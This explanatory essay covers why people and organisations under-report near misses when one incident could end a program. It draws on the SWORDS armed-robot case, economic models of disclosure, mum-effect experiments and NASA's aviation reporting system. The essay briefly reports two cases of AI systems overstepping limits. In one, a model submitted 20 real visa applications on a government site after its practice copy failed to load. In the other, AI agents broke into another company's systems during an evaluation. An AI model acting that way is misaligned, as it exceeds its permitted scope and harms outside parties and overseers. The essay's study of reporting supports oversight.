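# How the threat of program cancellation after one incident shapes incident reporting

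## Near misses, incident reports and the fear that one failure ends a program

Incident reporting means telling an employer, a regulator or the public about an event that caused harm or nearly did. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long relied on it, both to learn from failures and to hold someone responsible for them. Governments are now writing incident reporting rules for artificial intelligence. A report can also hurt the people who make it. If their program is new and its budget uncertain, they may believe that one bad event, or even news of one, will end it. An Army official stated this belief plainly when speaking about the first armed ground robots the United States sent to war.

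### The SWORDS robots

The robots were called SWORDS, short for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Direct-Action System. Their maker, Foster-Miller, mounted a remote-controlled gun on its TALON bomb-disposal robot. A soldier at a terminal drove the robot and fired its light machine gun, and the robot did not choose targets itself. The Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

In April 2008, an audience member at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh asked Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground combat systems, what had happened to the Army's armed ground robots. Fahey said that the gun had moved when nobody meant it to, although it had never fired on its own. He then spoke of a delay of 10 to 20 years. Two magazines reported his answer, but they gave their readers different impressions of what he meant by the delay.

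Popular Mechanics put Fahey's remark at the end of a paragraph about a failure. In the version reproduced in the opswarfare blog post *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"* (2008), the gun swings the wrong way, "the plug got pulled fast", and nobody gets hurt. Fahey then observes that "once you've done something that's really bad", a second try can take 10 or 20 years. In that order, the remark seems to mean that SWORDS had done something really bad and the Army would now wait. Gizmodo took it that way in *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq*, whose headline ended with "Army Pulls Plug for 10-20 Years".

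National Defense printed a longer quotation in Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in which Fahey said that "if something goes wrong" the Army might have to do without armed robots for 10 to 20 years. That is a warning about a future failure and a reason to get the engineering right first. This reading is better supported because Magnuson's quotation includes the "if" that the shorter one lacks, and because Popular Mechanics itself explained before the end of the month that Fahey had meant nearly the opposite of a verdict on SWORDS.

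The story that the Army had withdrawn the robots was also wrong. Fahey wrote in an email that they were still deployed, and a Foster-Miller spokesperson said there had been three uncommanded movements, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint caused another, and in the other a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. All three happened before the robot's safety certification, which Engadget dates to 2006. Magnuson found, however, that the three deployed machines were parked behind sandbags as fixed guns because senior Army leaders did not want to send them on combat missions, and a Foster-Miller vice president asked why the Army didn't just use a tripod.

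It is harder to say whether the uncommanded movements ended SWORDS. Money was short before the story broke. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (Military.com, August 2007) quotes an Army spokesman who blamed limited funding for holding up 80 more robots, which were never built. The Army also had no settled idea of what to do with the machines, as a colonel admits in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016). An Army statement in Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) mentions unresolved technical issues and a lack of funding in the same sentence, without connecting them. Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* put more weight on mistrust and traced it to a demonstration for senior officers at which the chassis, rather than the gun, moved by itself. The accounts disagree about which part moved and when, and the program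 had ordinary budget trouble as well as a loss of confidence.

Harm does not always end a weapons program, either. The V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft whose maintenance records Marines falsified, went into service even though 30 people died in its test flights, as Popular Mechanics pointed out in a passage that appears in The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*.

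Reporting, however, depends on what people believe at the time. A senior official believed that one serious accident could keep armed ground robots out of the Army for a decade or more. The same official described the fault to a room full of strangers, so the SWORDS case doesn't prove that such a belief keeps people silent. But after the headlines appeared, the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, took almost everything about SWORDS off its website and left its denial there in large bold letters, according to Strange Horizons, a speculative-fiction magazine that ran a long article on the affair. The company may have feared for the program, or this may have been routine public relations.

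### Near misses, incidents and two kinds of silence

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit. If a gun swings round without a command and hits nobody, that is a near miss, unless the test rules forbid such movement, which makes it an incident.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The US aviation rule in the eCFR, the online federal code, defines an incident as an occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", which includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study that draws on nine American industries, also counts near misses as incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST,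 NSA and CISA for companies that train highly capable AI agents, separates the two. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside was affected. A near miss is an occurrence that did not reach this point but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

Under-reporting means knowing about an event that a rule or stated practice covers and failing to report it, reporting it late, or softening the report. Non-detection means that nobody reported the event because nobody noticed it.

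*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why the difference between non-detection and under-reporting matters. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, and the company disclosed this in October. These dates alone don't show whether the problem went undetected or unreported over the summer. If nobody looked at the logs until September, it went undetected, and the remedy is better monitoring. If an engineer saw the first applications in May and told no one, it went unreported, and better monitoring would not have fixed that.

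*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) leaves the same question open on a larger scale. It says that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents that had not been "discovered or disclosed". That phrase covers both incidents that developers had missed and incidents they had known about but not disclosed. Reporting rules also don't cover every incident. California officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents, at Hugging Face, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A developer that stays quiet about an event outside every rule and stated practice may deserve criticism, but it has not under-reported in the sense used here.

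A program can be canceled because harm occurred, which is the threat Fahey was talking about, or because its developer reported a near miss or a problem. Someone who fears only cancellation after an accident has a good reason to collect every near miss and fix its cause, while someone who fears cancellation after a report has a reason to keep quiet. Most programs probably face some mixture of the two threats, and outsiders rarely know the proportions.

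### From the worker to the organisation, and from the organisation outward

A report usually travels in two steps. A worker tells the organisation, and the organisation tells a regulator or the public.

A technician may not report an incident or near miss for fear of a reprimand, or simply because they don't want to be the person who ended a project that forty colleagues depend on. If they stay silent, even their managers don't find out. *Just Culture*, from Luxembourg's aviation authority (DAC), states that safety events generally come to light only if the staff involved report them.

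Fear can also stop an organisation from reporting an incident to outsiders, when its managers know what happened but expect to lose a permit, a contract or their investors. In AI, such reporting has mostly been voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments want this to change. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications, and that a White House task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

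A firm can report faults freely among its own staff and still disclose little to outsiders. Foster-Miller could name the cause of each uncommanded movement and the repairs it had made, so the company had evidently been told of the faults, but it gave the public that list only in reply to the press. Internal reporting and outside disclosure also affect each other, because a worker who knows that every internal report goes straight to a regulator may hesitate to write one.

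Immunity is one of several protections meant to reduce the worker's fear. It is a promise not to punish the reporter for the reported event, usually with exceptions. DAC Luxembourg's *Just Culture Body* explains that European aviation law bars employers from sanctioning staff for reporting a safety event, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate breach of the rules, and that the same protection covers anyone named in the report.

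Confidentiality is a promise not to reveal who made a report or what it contains. With an anonymous report, by contrast, even the recipient never learns the reporter's name and so cannot ask them follow-up questions. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots and other aviation staff, depends on confidentiality.

Just culture is a rule about which acts deserve blame. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) protects front-line staff from punishment for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A pilot can therefore be punished for flying drunk but not for an honest mistake. Cases between these two are harder, and their outcome depends largely on who judges them.

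These protections all cover individuals, but they don't stop a ministry from closing the program those people work on. An organisation that wants protection for itself needs a safe harbor, a legal provision that, under set conditions, shields it from penalty or liability for what it discloses. A safe harbor limits only legal consequences, so a customer who has lost confidence can still withdraw, as the Army more or less did with SWORDS.

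### Why silence is hard to count

Reports are easy to count and unreported events are not. A simple identity shows the trouble. Let N be the number of events, d the share of them that somebody notices, and r the share of noticed events that somebody reports. The number of reports is then

R = N × d × r

and a regulator normally sees only R. Take an invented example with 1,000 events, half of them noticed and a fifth of those reported, which gives 100 reports. Next year there are 200. Perhaps the number of events doubled. Perhaps new sensors caught all of them instead of half. Or perhaps staff came to trust the system and reported two in five. The first explanation means more danger and the last means more candour, yet the total is the same. A fall in reports is no easier to read.

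The SWORDS papers are a small example of this problem. In May 2006 Foster-Miller's program manager and the Army's project officer briefed an industry symposium on the robot. Their slides, *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006), list radio interference, trouble driving in rain and a new kill switch, but no uncommanded movement. The omission may be innocent, because a symposium talk is not a safety report and because Foster-Miller dated the movements only loosely, to the robot's development, so some may have happened after the talk. Only the Army's own test files could settle whether the slides left out movements that had already happened.

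Researchers can measure underreporting with a record audit. They take a source that exists whether or not anyone chose to report, such as patient charts, maintenance logs or flight data, and count how many of the events in it also appear in the reporting system. An audit finds only events that left a trace, and it does not show that the worker recognised the event as reportable. Anonymous surveys give more direct evidence of motive. Researchers ask staff whether they have withheld anything, and why, but the results depend on the respondents' memory and honesty. Researchers can also study changes in the rules. If a government grants or removes protection on a given date, the underlying danger is unlikely to jump on the same day, so a sudden change in reports probably reflects willingness to report. A comparison group that kept its old rules makes this inference much safer.

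Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But a bird strike often leaves physical evidence and seldom embarrasses the pilot, so this rate is a weak guide to how often people report events that do embarrass someone.

### The question in dispute

Do the people who run a program keep near misses to themselves when a single incident could end it, and which rules would lead them to report more?

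Supporters of protected reporting argue that people who expect punishment or cancellation will stay silent, and that nobody can repair a fault they have not heard about. They therefore accept some loss of public scrutiny in order to shield the reporter, the report or both. Supporters of public accountability argue that an organisation will use secrecy to protect a threatened program, and that those who bear the risk have a right to know about it. They hold that duties to disclose, outside investigation and penalties for concealment bring out more information than promises of leniency do. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because fines for past harm can deter the voluntary reports that learning depends on. GovAI nonetheless combines the two approaches, asking for mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of the serious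 ones, and trial safe harbors for developers that come forward early.

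## Why a developer might stay silent, and when the argument fails

The argument that developers will hide near misses when their program is threatened with cancellation has four premises, each of which can fail in practice. The developer, whether an engineer, a manager or a whole company, must know about the near miss, be able to keep it from whoever has the power to cancel, want the program to survive, and expect a report to make cancellation more likely. If all four hold and the developer has no other reason to report, silence is the developer's better choice.

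### What could make each premise false

Employees may not tell managers about a near miss because too many of their colleagues also noticed it. Insiya Hussain and Subra Tangirala found that as a problem became common knowledge among front-line staff, each of them grew less willing to raise it with top management, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2019). The researchers attributed this to the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will act. They surveyed 132 employees and 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company, then ran a laboratory experiment with 163 students and an online one with 440 American workers, according to the Institute for Public Relations. This effect can keep staff quiet even when they don't fear for a program, so their silence is weak evidence of fear.

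Whether a developer can keep an incident secret depends on who else might reveal it. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes the case of GlaxoSmithKline and its diabetes drug Avandia. Outside researchers published evidence of a heart risk in 2007, and four employees told the government that the company had concealed two earlier internal studies. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered the withheld safety data. A near miss is easier to keep secret than a dangerous drug because it leaves no injured people for outsiders to count.

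The developer may also care about something more than the program. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, remark that nobody need worry about a pilot's incentive to report a faulty aircraft, because the pilot flies in it too. They add that an airline that doubted a mechanic's honesty could send the mechanic along on the flight. But people who run risky programs are often not exposed to the danger themselves, and a manager who expects to change jobs in two years has less to lose from a later accident than the people who stay.

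The sponsor may respond to a report with money, time or engineering help rather than the cancellation the developer fears. Staying silent is also risky, because the fault remains and may cause an accident that ends the program. Silence is therefore the safer choice for the program only if it is less likely than a report to end it.

### An illustration

In an invented example, a program is worth 100 to its developer. An unreported fault carries a 10% chance of an accident that ends the program, so silence is worth 90. Reporting the fault leads to a repair that cuts that chance to 2%, but it also brings cancellation with probability c. Reporting is therefore worth (1 − c) × 98, which matches or exceeds the value of silence only if c is at most about 8%.

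| Version of the example | Value of silence | Value of reporting | Reporting pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | (1 − c) × 98 | about 8% |
| Concealment carries an expected penalty of 20 | 70 | (1 − c) × 98 | about 29% |
| An accident ends the program only half the time | 95 | (1 − c) × 99 | about 4% |
| Half the risk falls after the manager has left | 95 | (1 − c) × 99 | about 4% |
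| The developer can repair the fault in secret | 98 | (1 − c) × 98 | 0% |
| Secret repair, with an expected penalty of 20 | 78 | (1 − c) × 98 | about 20% |

An expected penalty of 20, such as a fine of 40 with an even chance of discovery, more than triples the risk of cancellation that a developer will accept in order to report. The manager who expects to leave is in the same position as one whose sponsor forgives half of all accidents, because each bears only half of the danger.

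The general rule is short. Let p be the chance of an accident if the developer stays silent, q the chance after a report and a repair, k the chance that an accident ends the program, and F the expected penalty for concealment as a share of the program's value. Reporting pays if

c < [k(p − q) + F] / (1 − kq)

k measures the threat of cancellation after an accident, which Fahey described, and c measures the threat of cancellation after a report. A higher k raises the limit on c, and if c is zero, k alone is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If a sponsor forgives every accident but sometimes cancels after a report, and nobody punishes concealment, the limit is zero and the developer always does better by staying silent.

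The two threats probably rise and fall together, since a sponsor who would close a program after an accident is likely to be nervous about warnings as well. In the example, with no penalty for concealment, a developer gains from reporting only if a report is less than about a twelfth as likely as an accident to end the program. This threshold reflects the eight percentage points of accident risk that the repair removes, and it hardly changes as the sponsor becomes more nervous overall. The threshold is lower when a near miss points to a smaller danger. If the developer thinks the fault has a 2% chance of ending the program, falling to 0.4% after the repair, then c, the chance that a report ends the program, must stay below about 1.6%. Developers who underestimate their own risks will therefore stay silent more often than the true figures would justify.

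The rows on secret repair show that the example's weakest assumption is that a fault gets repaired only if it is reported. Many developers can fix a fault without telling anyone outside, so fear of cancellation after an accident gives them no reason to tell a regulator. A secret repair makes the program safer, but a second developer using the same part learns nothing. Only a penalty for concealment or a reward for disclosure would give these developers a reason to report.

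### Why acting on warnings is costly

The example takes c as given, but a sponsor has some control over it. The economists Levitt and Snyder worked out what a sponsor should choose. In their model, the sponsor first offers a manager a pay scheme. The manager then works hard or slacks, and the sponsor cannot see which. Next, the manager alone learns the project's chance of success, x, and reports a figure for it. The sponsor then cancels the project or lets it run. A success earns the sponsor G, and a failure costs the sponsor B. The manager's pay cannot fall below a fixed floor.

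Suppose first that the sponsor cannot cancel the project. She then pays the manager a bonus for success, and his pay does not depend on what he reports. He has no reason to lie, so she pays nothing extra for the truth. The same is true if she can act on his warning and still see whether the project succeeds, for example by licensing another firm's technology as a fallback. Levitt and Snyder conclude that bad news is not in itself hard to communicate.

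A manager has a reason to hide trouble when his employer cancels projects based on his reports. If he gets nothing extra after a cancellation, he will call a poor project a good one and hope for the success bonus. To get an honest answer, she has to pay him something when he admits that the project is in trouble. But once a project is cancelled, nobody can learn whether it would have worked, so a manager who slacked gets the same cancellation pay as one who worked hard and had bad luck. Because slacking now costs him less, she has to raise the success bonus to restore his effort, and that extra pay is the cost of acting on early warnings.

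The manager therefore earns the most if the project succeeds, the least if it continues on his word and then fails, and something in between if the sponsor cancels it after his warning. If she paid him no more after a warning than after an unannounced failure, he would have no reason to warn her.

Levitt and Snyder find that a sponsor does better if she promises in advance to let some projects run even though they are expected to lose money. A project breaks even on average when xG equals (1 − x)B, which happens at x = B/(B + G). A sponsor considering only the current project would cancel it below that point. But just below break-even, letting a project continue costs her almost nothing, and every project that runs to the end gives her evidence about effort, which lets her offer a smaller bonus.

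A second invented example uses their formulas. Success earns 30 and failure costs 30, so a project breaks even at a 50% chance of success. If the manager slacks, his project's chance of success is drawn at random between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. If he works hard, which costs him 0.6, the project gets the higher of two such draws. His pay cannot fall below zero.

A sponsor who never asks for warnings and never cancels can motivate hard work with a success bonus of 3.6, and her expected profit is 7.6. If she instead cancels every project with a chance of success below 50%, she has to double the bonus to 7.2 and pay 3.6 for each canceled project. Her expected profit falls to 7.4, even though she avoids many failures. If she cancels only projects with a chance of success below about one third, a bonus of 4.9 and cancellation pay of 1.6 are enough, and her expected profit rises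 to about 8.6.

The best policy depends on the sponsor promising not to cancel when the manager reports a 40% chance of success. She will be tempted to break that promise, because he has already put in the effort by then and canceling would save her money. If he expects her to cancel, her profit falls back to 7.4. She could also give up on getting hard work from him, pay the minimum and cancel below 50%, which yields 7.5. Both are worse than the 7.6 she gets by never asking for a report. Levitt and Snyder show more generally that a sponsor who cannot commit herself may prefer not to seek early warning.

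The sponsor can make the promise credible by letting the manager decide whether to cancel. With the right pay, he stops the project at exactly the cutoff the sponsor would have chosen, because below it the cancellation pay is worth more to him than a small chance of the bonus. Levitt and Snyder also mention moving a team off site with its own budget, or having a sponsor who is too busy to interfere. Outside auditors avoid part of the problem because they did not work on the project, but an auditor who later discovers that they missed a fault has the same reason to hide it as the manager does.

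The model assumes that money can make up for a canceled project. That may be true for a hired contractor, but it is doubtful for an engineer who has spent ten years on a machine and believes in it. The losses in the model also fall on the sponsor, who is entitled to risk her own money. If a robot shoots the wrong person, part of the loss falls on people who never agreed to the promise to keep the project running. That promise is much harder to defend for a dangerous project than for an unprofitable one. A promise to pause and repair before considering cancellation would preserve some of the incentive to report at less risk to others. Levitt and Snyder support the model with anecdotes and say that a lack of systematic data prevents a direct test.

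### Extension or cancellation after a setback

A sponsor can adopt a policy between always canceling and always forgiving. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) study a contractor who can hide idleness by inventing setbacks or by reporting real ones late. They find that the best contract has a soft deadline and a bonus for early delivery. When the contractor reports a setback late in the schedule, the sponsor decides partly at random whether to extend the project or end it.

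Feng and colleagues derive the odds of cancellation in a 2021 version of this mechanism. A project needs a fixed period of work without a setback, for example 12 months, and each setback restarts that period. If the contractor reports a setback with 20 months left before the deadline, the sponsor does nothing, because there is still time to finish. If only nine months are left, there is not enough time, so the sponsor either extends the remaining time to 12 months, with probability 9/12, or cancels the project, with probability 3/12. The average time remaining is still nine months, so reporting the setback does not reduce the contractor's expected time.

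The sponsor needs the element of chance because both fixed rules fail. Under a firm deadline, a contractor who suffers a late setback can no longer finish in time and has an incentive to pocket the operating money until the deadline. If every reported setback brings an extension, the contractor can keep reporting setbacks forever. Feng and colleagues set the size of the penalty so that a contractor gains nothing by sitting idle for a while before reporting a real setback.

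This scheme also depends on a promise. Finishing the project is always worthwhile in this model, so after a setback the sponsor is tempted to extend the project rather than cancel it, the opposite of the temptation in Levitt and Snyder's model. In the 2022 version, Feng and colleagues find that a sponsor who cannot commit to the odds of cancellation gives the contractor a longer schedule from the start, which makes the project less likely to reach the point where chance decides whether it is canceled.

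These odds do not apply directly to safety reports. The setbacks in the model delay the project and injure nobody. More importantly, a contractor who hides one will eventually fail to deliver, and the sponsor will notice. A near miss has no delivery date that would reveal it, so the fault can stay hidden for years without causing an accident, and the developer may reasonably hope it never causes one. A reporting scheme for near misses therefore needs another way to discover them, or a reward for developers who report them.

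### What an audience can infer from silence

A rival prediction is that silence protects nobody. Suppose that every developer knows how safe its program is on a scale from 1 to 10 and can prove its score at no cost, and that the public knows this. Developers with a 10 will disclose it. The public then knows that a silent developer has at most a 9, so developers with a 9 disclose too, to avoid being confused with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened in practice, reporting rules would hardly be needed, because the public would treat silence as an admission of poor safety.

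Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender who had private information and a receiver who had to guess it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback on their guesses. The senders' expectations of the receivers were accurate on average, so staying silent was usually a reasonable choice for those who did it.

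That game favours unravelling because the receiver knows that the sender has something to disclose. With near misses, the audience usually doesn't know even that. Suppose one developer in ten has a serious near miss in a given year. If all of them conceal it, a regulator can only put the chance that a silent developer is hiding one at 10%, the same as before. If half of them come forward, the chance for each silent developer falls to about 5%. Developers that hide a near miss therefore look just like those with nothing to hide, and they look better as others become more honest. Requiring every developer to report either its near misses or that it had none removes some of this cover, because a developer hiding one must then break the rule or lie.

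Marinovic and Varas also start from the fact that honesty by others makes silence more attractive. They model a firm whose manager privately learns of good and bad developments and wants a high share price. Announcing good news hurts the firm, for instance because competitors learn from it. Hiding bad news is risky because it may come out anyway, and the firm then faces a lawsuit for withholding it. In this model, the threat of a lawsuit cannot make every firm disclose bad news promptly. If investors believed it did, they would take silence as proof that a firm was doing well and bid up its share price, so a firm in trouble could gain by staying silent.

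Full disclosure therefore cannot last. Marinovic and Varas find that once the share price has fallen to a certain level, the firm releases bad news with a probability that depends on how quickly outside news arrives and on the costs of a lawsuit and of announcing good news. Litigation risk leads the firm to disclose some of its bad news, but not all of it.

They also consider a whistle-blower who can investigate the firm at a cost and receives a reward for proving concealment. Some concealment always remains, however large the penalty, because if firms never hid anything, nobody would pay to investigate them and the risk of being caught would disappear. In another version, the firm's income has a fixed end date, such as the expiry of a patent. Firms then delay bad news and release it in a cluster shortly before that date. Marinovic and Varas described this prediction as new and untested,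 but it would be worth checking in programs that face a funding decision on a fixed date.

A falling share price is a milder threat than cancellation, so a listed company is easier to persuade to disclose bad news than a developer who expects to lose everything. Evidence from real companies is mixed. Firms share a good deal of adverse information, often earlier than the US securities regulator requires, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), and many managers believe that prompt disclosure deters lawsuits. But earlier research that Marinovic and Varas discuss suggested that disclosure triggers litigation. Schantl and Wagenhofer call the effect of litigation risk on disclosure a contentious issue in accounting research. If researchers disagree about the effect for listed companies, whose announcements they can count, nobody should be confident about its size for near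 misses.

### Experiments on passing on bad news

Some of the most relevant experiments come from research on failing software projects, where the reluctance to report trouble is known as the mum effect. Tan, Smith, Keil and Montealegre (2003) ran matched experiments in the United States and in a more collectivist culture. They varied whether the organisation was likely to reward or punish a person who reported bad news, and whether that person could expect to hide it for long. These factors correspond to two of the premises, the expected penalty for reporting and the ability to withhold a report. The researchers describe both as known influences on people's readiness to report.

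People seem to decide whether to report in several steps, rather than weighing these influences as the worked example suggests. In the usual model in this research, a person notices a problem, judges whether somebody ought to report it, decides whether that duty is theirs, and only then becomes willing or unwilling to speak. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) recounts an experiment by Keil and colleagues in which the organisation's climate affected willingness indirectly, by changing how personally responsible people felt for reporting. A person in a punishing workplace may therefore come to think that reporting is somebody else's job, without consciously choosing to conceal anything. An anonymous survey with the question "Have you withheld a report out of fear?" would miss this person.

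The link between responsibility and reporting is uncertain. In an experiment on reporting inside and outside the organisation, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001, *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*) found that people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command. A near-exact replication found the opposite on that point.

In one of Park's experiments, 192 undergraduates imagined that they were on a software team and had found a serious defect. Half read that the faulty part was their own responsibility, and half read that an outside vendor had built it. Delivery was either one month or 12 months away. Park expected students to report more readily when they could blame the vendor, because they would not be exposing themselves. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, by Park, Im and Keil, also addresses this prediction. The students rated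 their willingness to report on a scale from 1 to 7, along with how much at fault they felt and how urgent the problem seemed.

Students who could blame the vendor rated their own fault at about 1.9, while those who had read that the faulty part was theirs rated it at only about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. Students with 12 months to spare still rated the urgency above 5. The scenario therefore made students feel only moderately to blame and didn't make those with more time feel calm, so differences between the groups are likely to understate how strong blame would affect a real engineer. Park also excluded 33 of the 192 students because they failed a check on the scenario or didn't complete the questionnaire.

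Park recruited 310 students and kept 250 for a larger experiment that tested the same ideas as the research note *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects*. Park gave them eight versions of a story about a software bug that nobody else on the team knew about. The versions differed in whether the company had formal channels for criticism from below, whether the project manager welcomed or rejected bad news, and whether the top managers were similar to the student in ethnicity, age and gender. Park's measure of a "climate of silence" included whether speaking up seemed worth the effort and whether it seemed dangerous for the student's career.

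These measures are reasonable, but they concern a person's career rather than the survival of a program. A student who imagines annoying a manager has not spent years on the project and does not have colleagues whose jobs depend on it. Developers with those ties might stay silent more often than the experiments suggest, or they might be more eager to have the fault repaired before it ruins the program. To find out which, an experiment would have to vary the chance that an accident ends the program separately from the chance that a report does.

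## The case for protected, no-blame reporting

Supporters of protected reporting argue that the people involved in an incident often know things about it that nobody else does. A pilot who misheard an instruction learns of the mistake before any inspector does, and may be the only person who ever learns of it if no harm followed. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to find out why people acted as they did is to "simply ask the participants", who will generally answer if nobody can identify them or punish them for it.

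Reynard, who directed NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accident investigations cannot supply the same knowledge as incident reports. Accidents are rare, the pilots often die in them, and survivors have strong legal reasons not to admit a mistake. Near misses are common and leave the crew alive to describe them, usually with no lawsuit to worry about. Reynard wrote that people admitted human errors in more than 70% of ASRS reports.

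The argument also requires that what a regulator learns from reports be worth more than the punishments it gives up to get them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives an example of how it might be. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, so NASA alerted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which changed the procedure. Punishing pilots would not have uncovered the problem. Frank Munley, a safety consultant to a consumer group, told Congress in 1979 that scientific investigation did more about human error than "a punitive approach which ignores the intent of the violator". The total benefit of reporting is unknown because there is no way to count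 the crashes it prevented.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. According to NASA's accounts, no channel existed for warning other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, adds that United had told the FAA about the confusing language, and that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information.

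NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) presents this crash as the origin of ASRS, but fear of reporting played no part in it. The United crew did report, and a better channel would have carried their warning to the crew that later crashed.

Fear discouraged reporting when the FAA tried to run the channel itself. In April 1975 it announced an Aviation Safety Reporting Program that gave immunity to pilots and controllers who reported in time, except for crimes, accidents, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to the official FAA chronology reproduced in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). Pilots had reason to distrust the FAA because, Eisenbraun writes, aviation groups had helped it with an earlier study of near midair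 collisions and believed it had then manipulated or left out the data. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told AOPA that the 1975 program received no reports in six months, although Eisenbraun's account implies that a few came in.

The FAA then turned to NASA, which was already studying human error in aviation and had no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA had offered immunity from the start, so the main change was that NASA now held the reports. Pilots evidently put little value on immunity promised by an agency that would also learn their names.

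### How NASA removes the names

Reporters write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify a person or company, which may include replacing the airport with a fictitious one called "ZZZ", and NASA destroys the original report.

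Reynard explains that ASRS analysts may check a report only with the person who wrote it. ASRS therefore holds many first-hand accounts but few established facts. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA makes reporters two promises in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It will not seek their reports from NASA or use them for enforcement, unless they concern a crime or an accident. It also waives the penalty for some violations that it discovers by other means. In those cases the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

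- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

| Event | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
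|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, reported within 10 days, no earlier violation in five years | No | Yes |
| The same, reported late | No | No |
| The same, with an earlier violation in the past five years | No | No |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No |
| Accident | Yes | No |
| Crime | Yes | No |

Late reporters and deliberate violators lose the waiver but keep their confidentiality. However, NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, without removing the names.

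Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports. The waiver still gives pilots a reason to file, because the FAA can often detect a violation without their help. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, once flew into the corner of restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of the controller's instruction. Accascina filed a report because NASA had no interest in assigning blame and because filing brought limited immunity. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, whereas an overseer of AI companies would depend on what the companies volunteered. A waiver offers little if nobody outside can detect an event, because staying silent already avoids the penalty.

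### Report volumes and the 2025 review

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025 to renew the system's federal approval, estimated that it would receive up to 126,000 reports a year. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts.

About 85% of the estimated intake comes from airlines, which forward reports that staff have filed with the company's own program. These programs are usually based on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and offer their own limited immunity. Most people whose reports reach NASA have already told their employer, so the large total is weak evidence that people tell NASA what they would hide at work.

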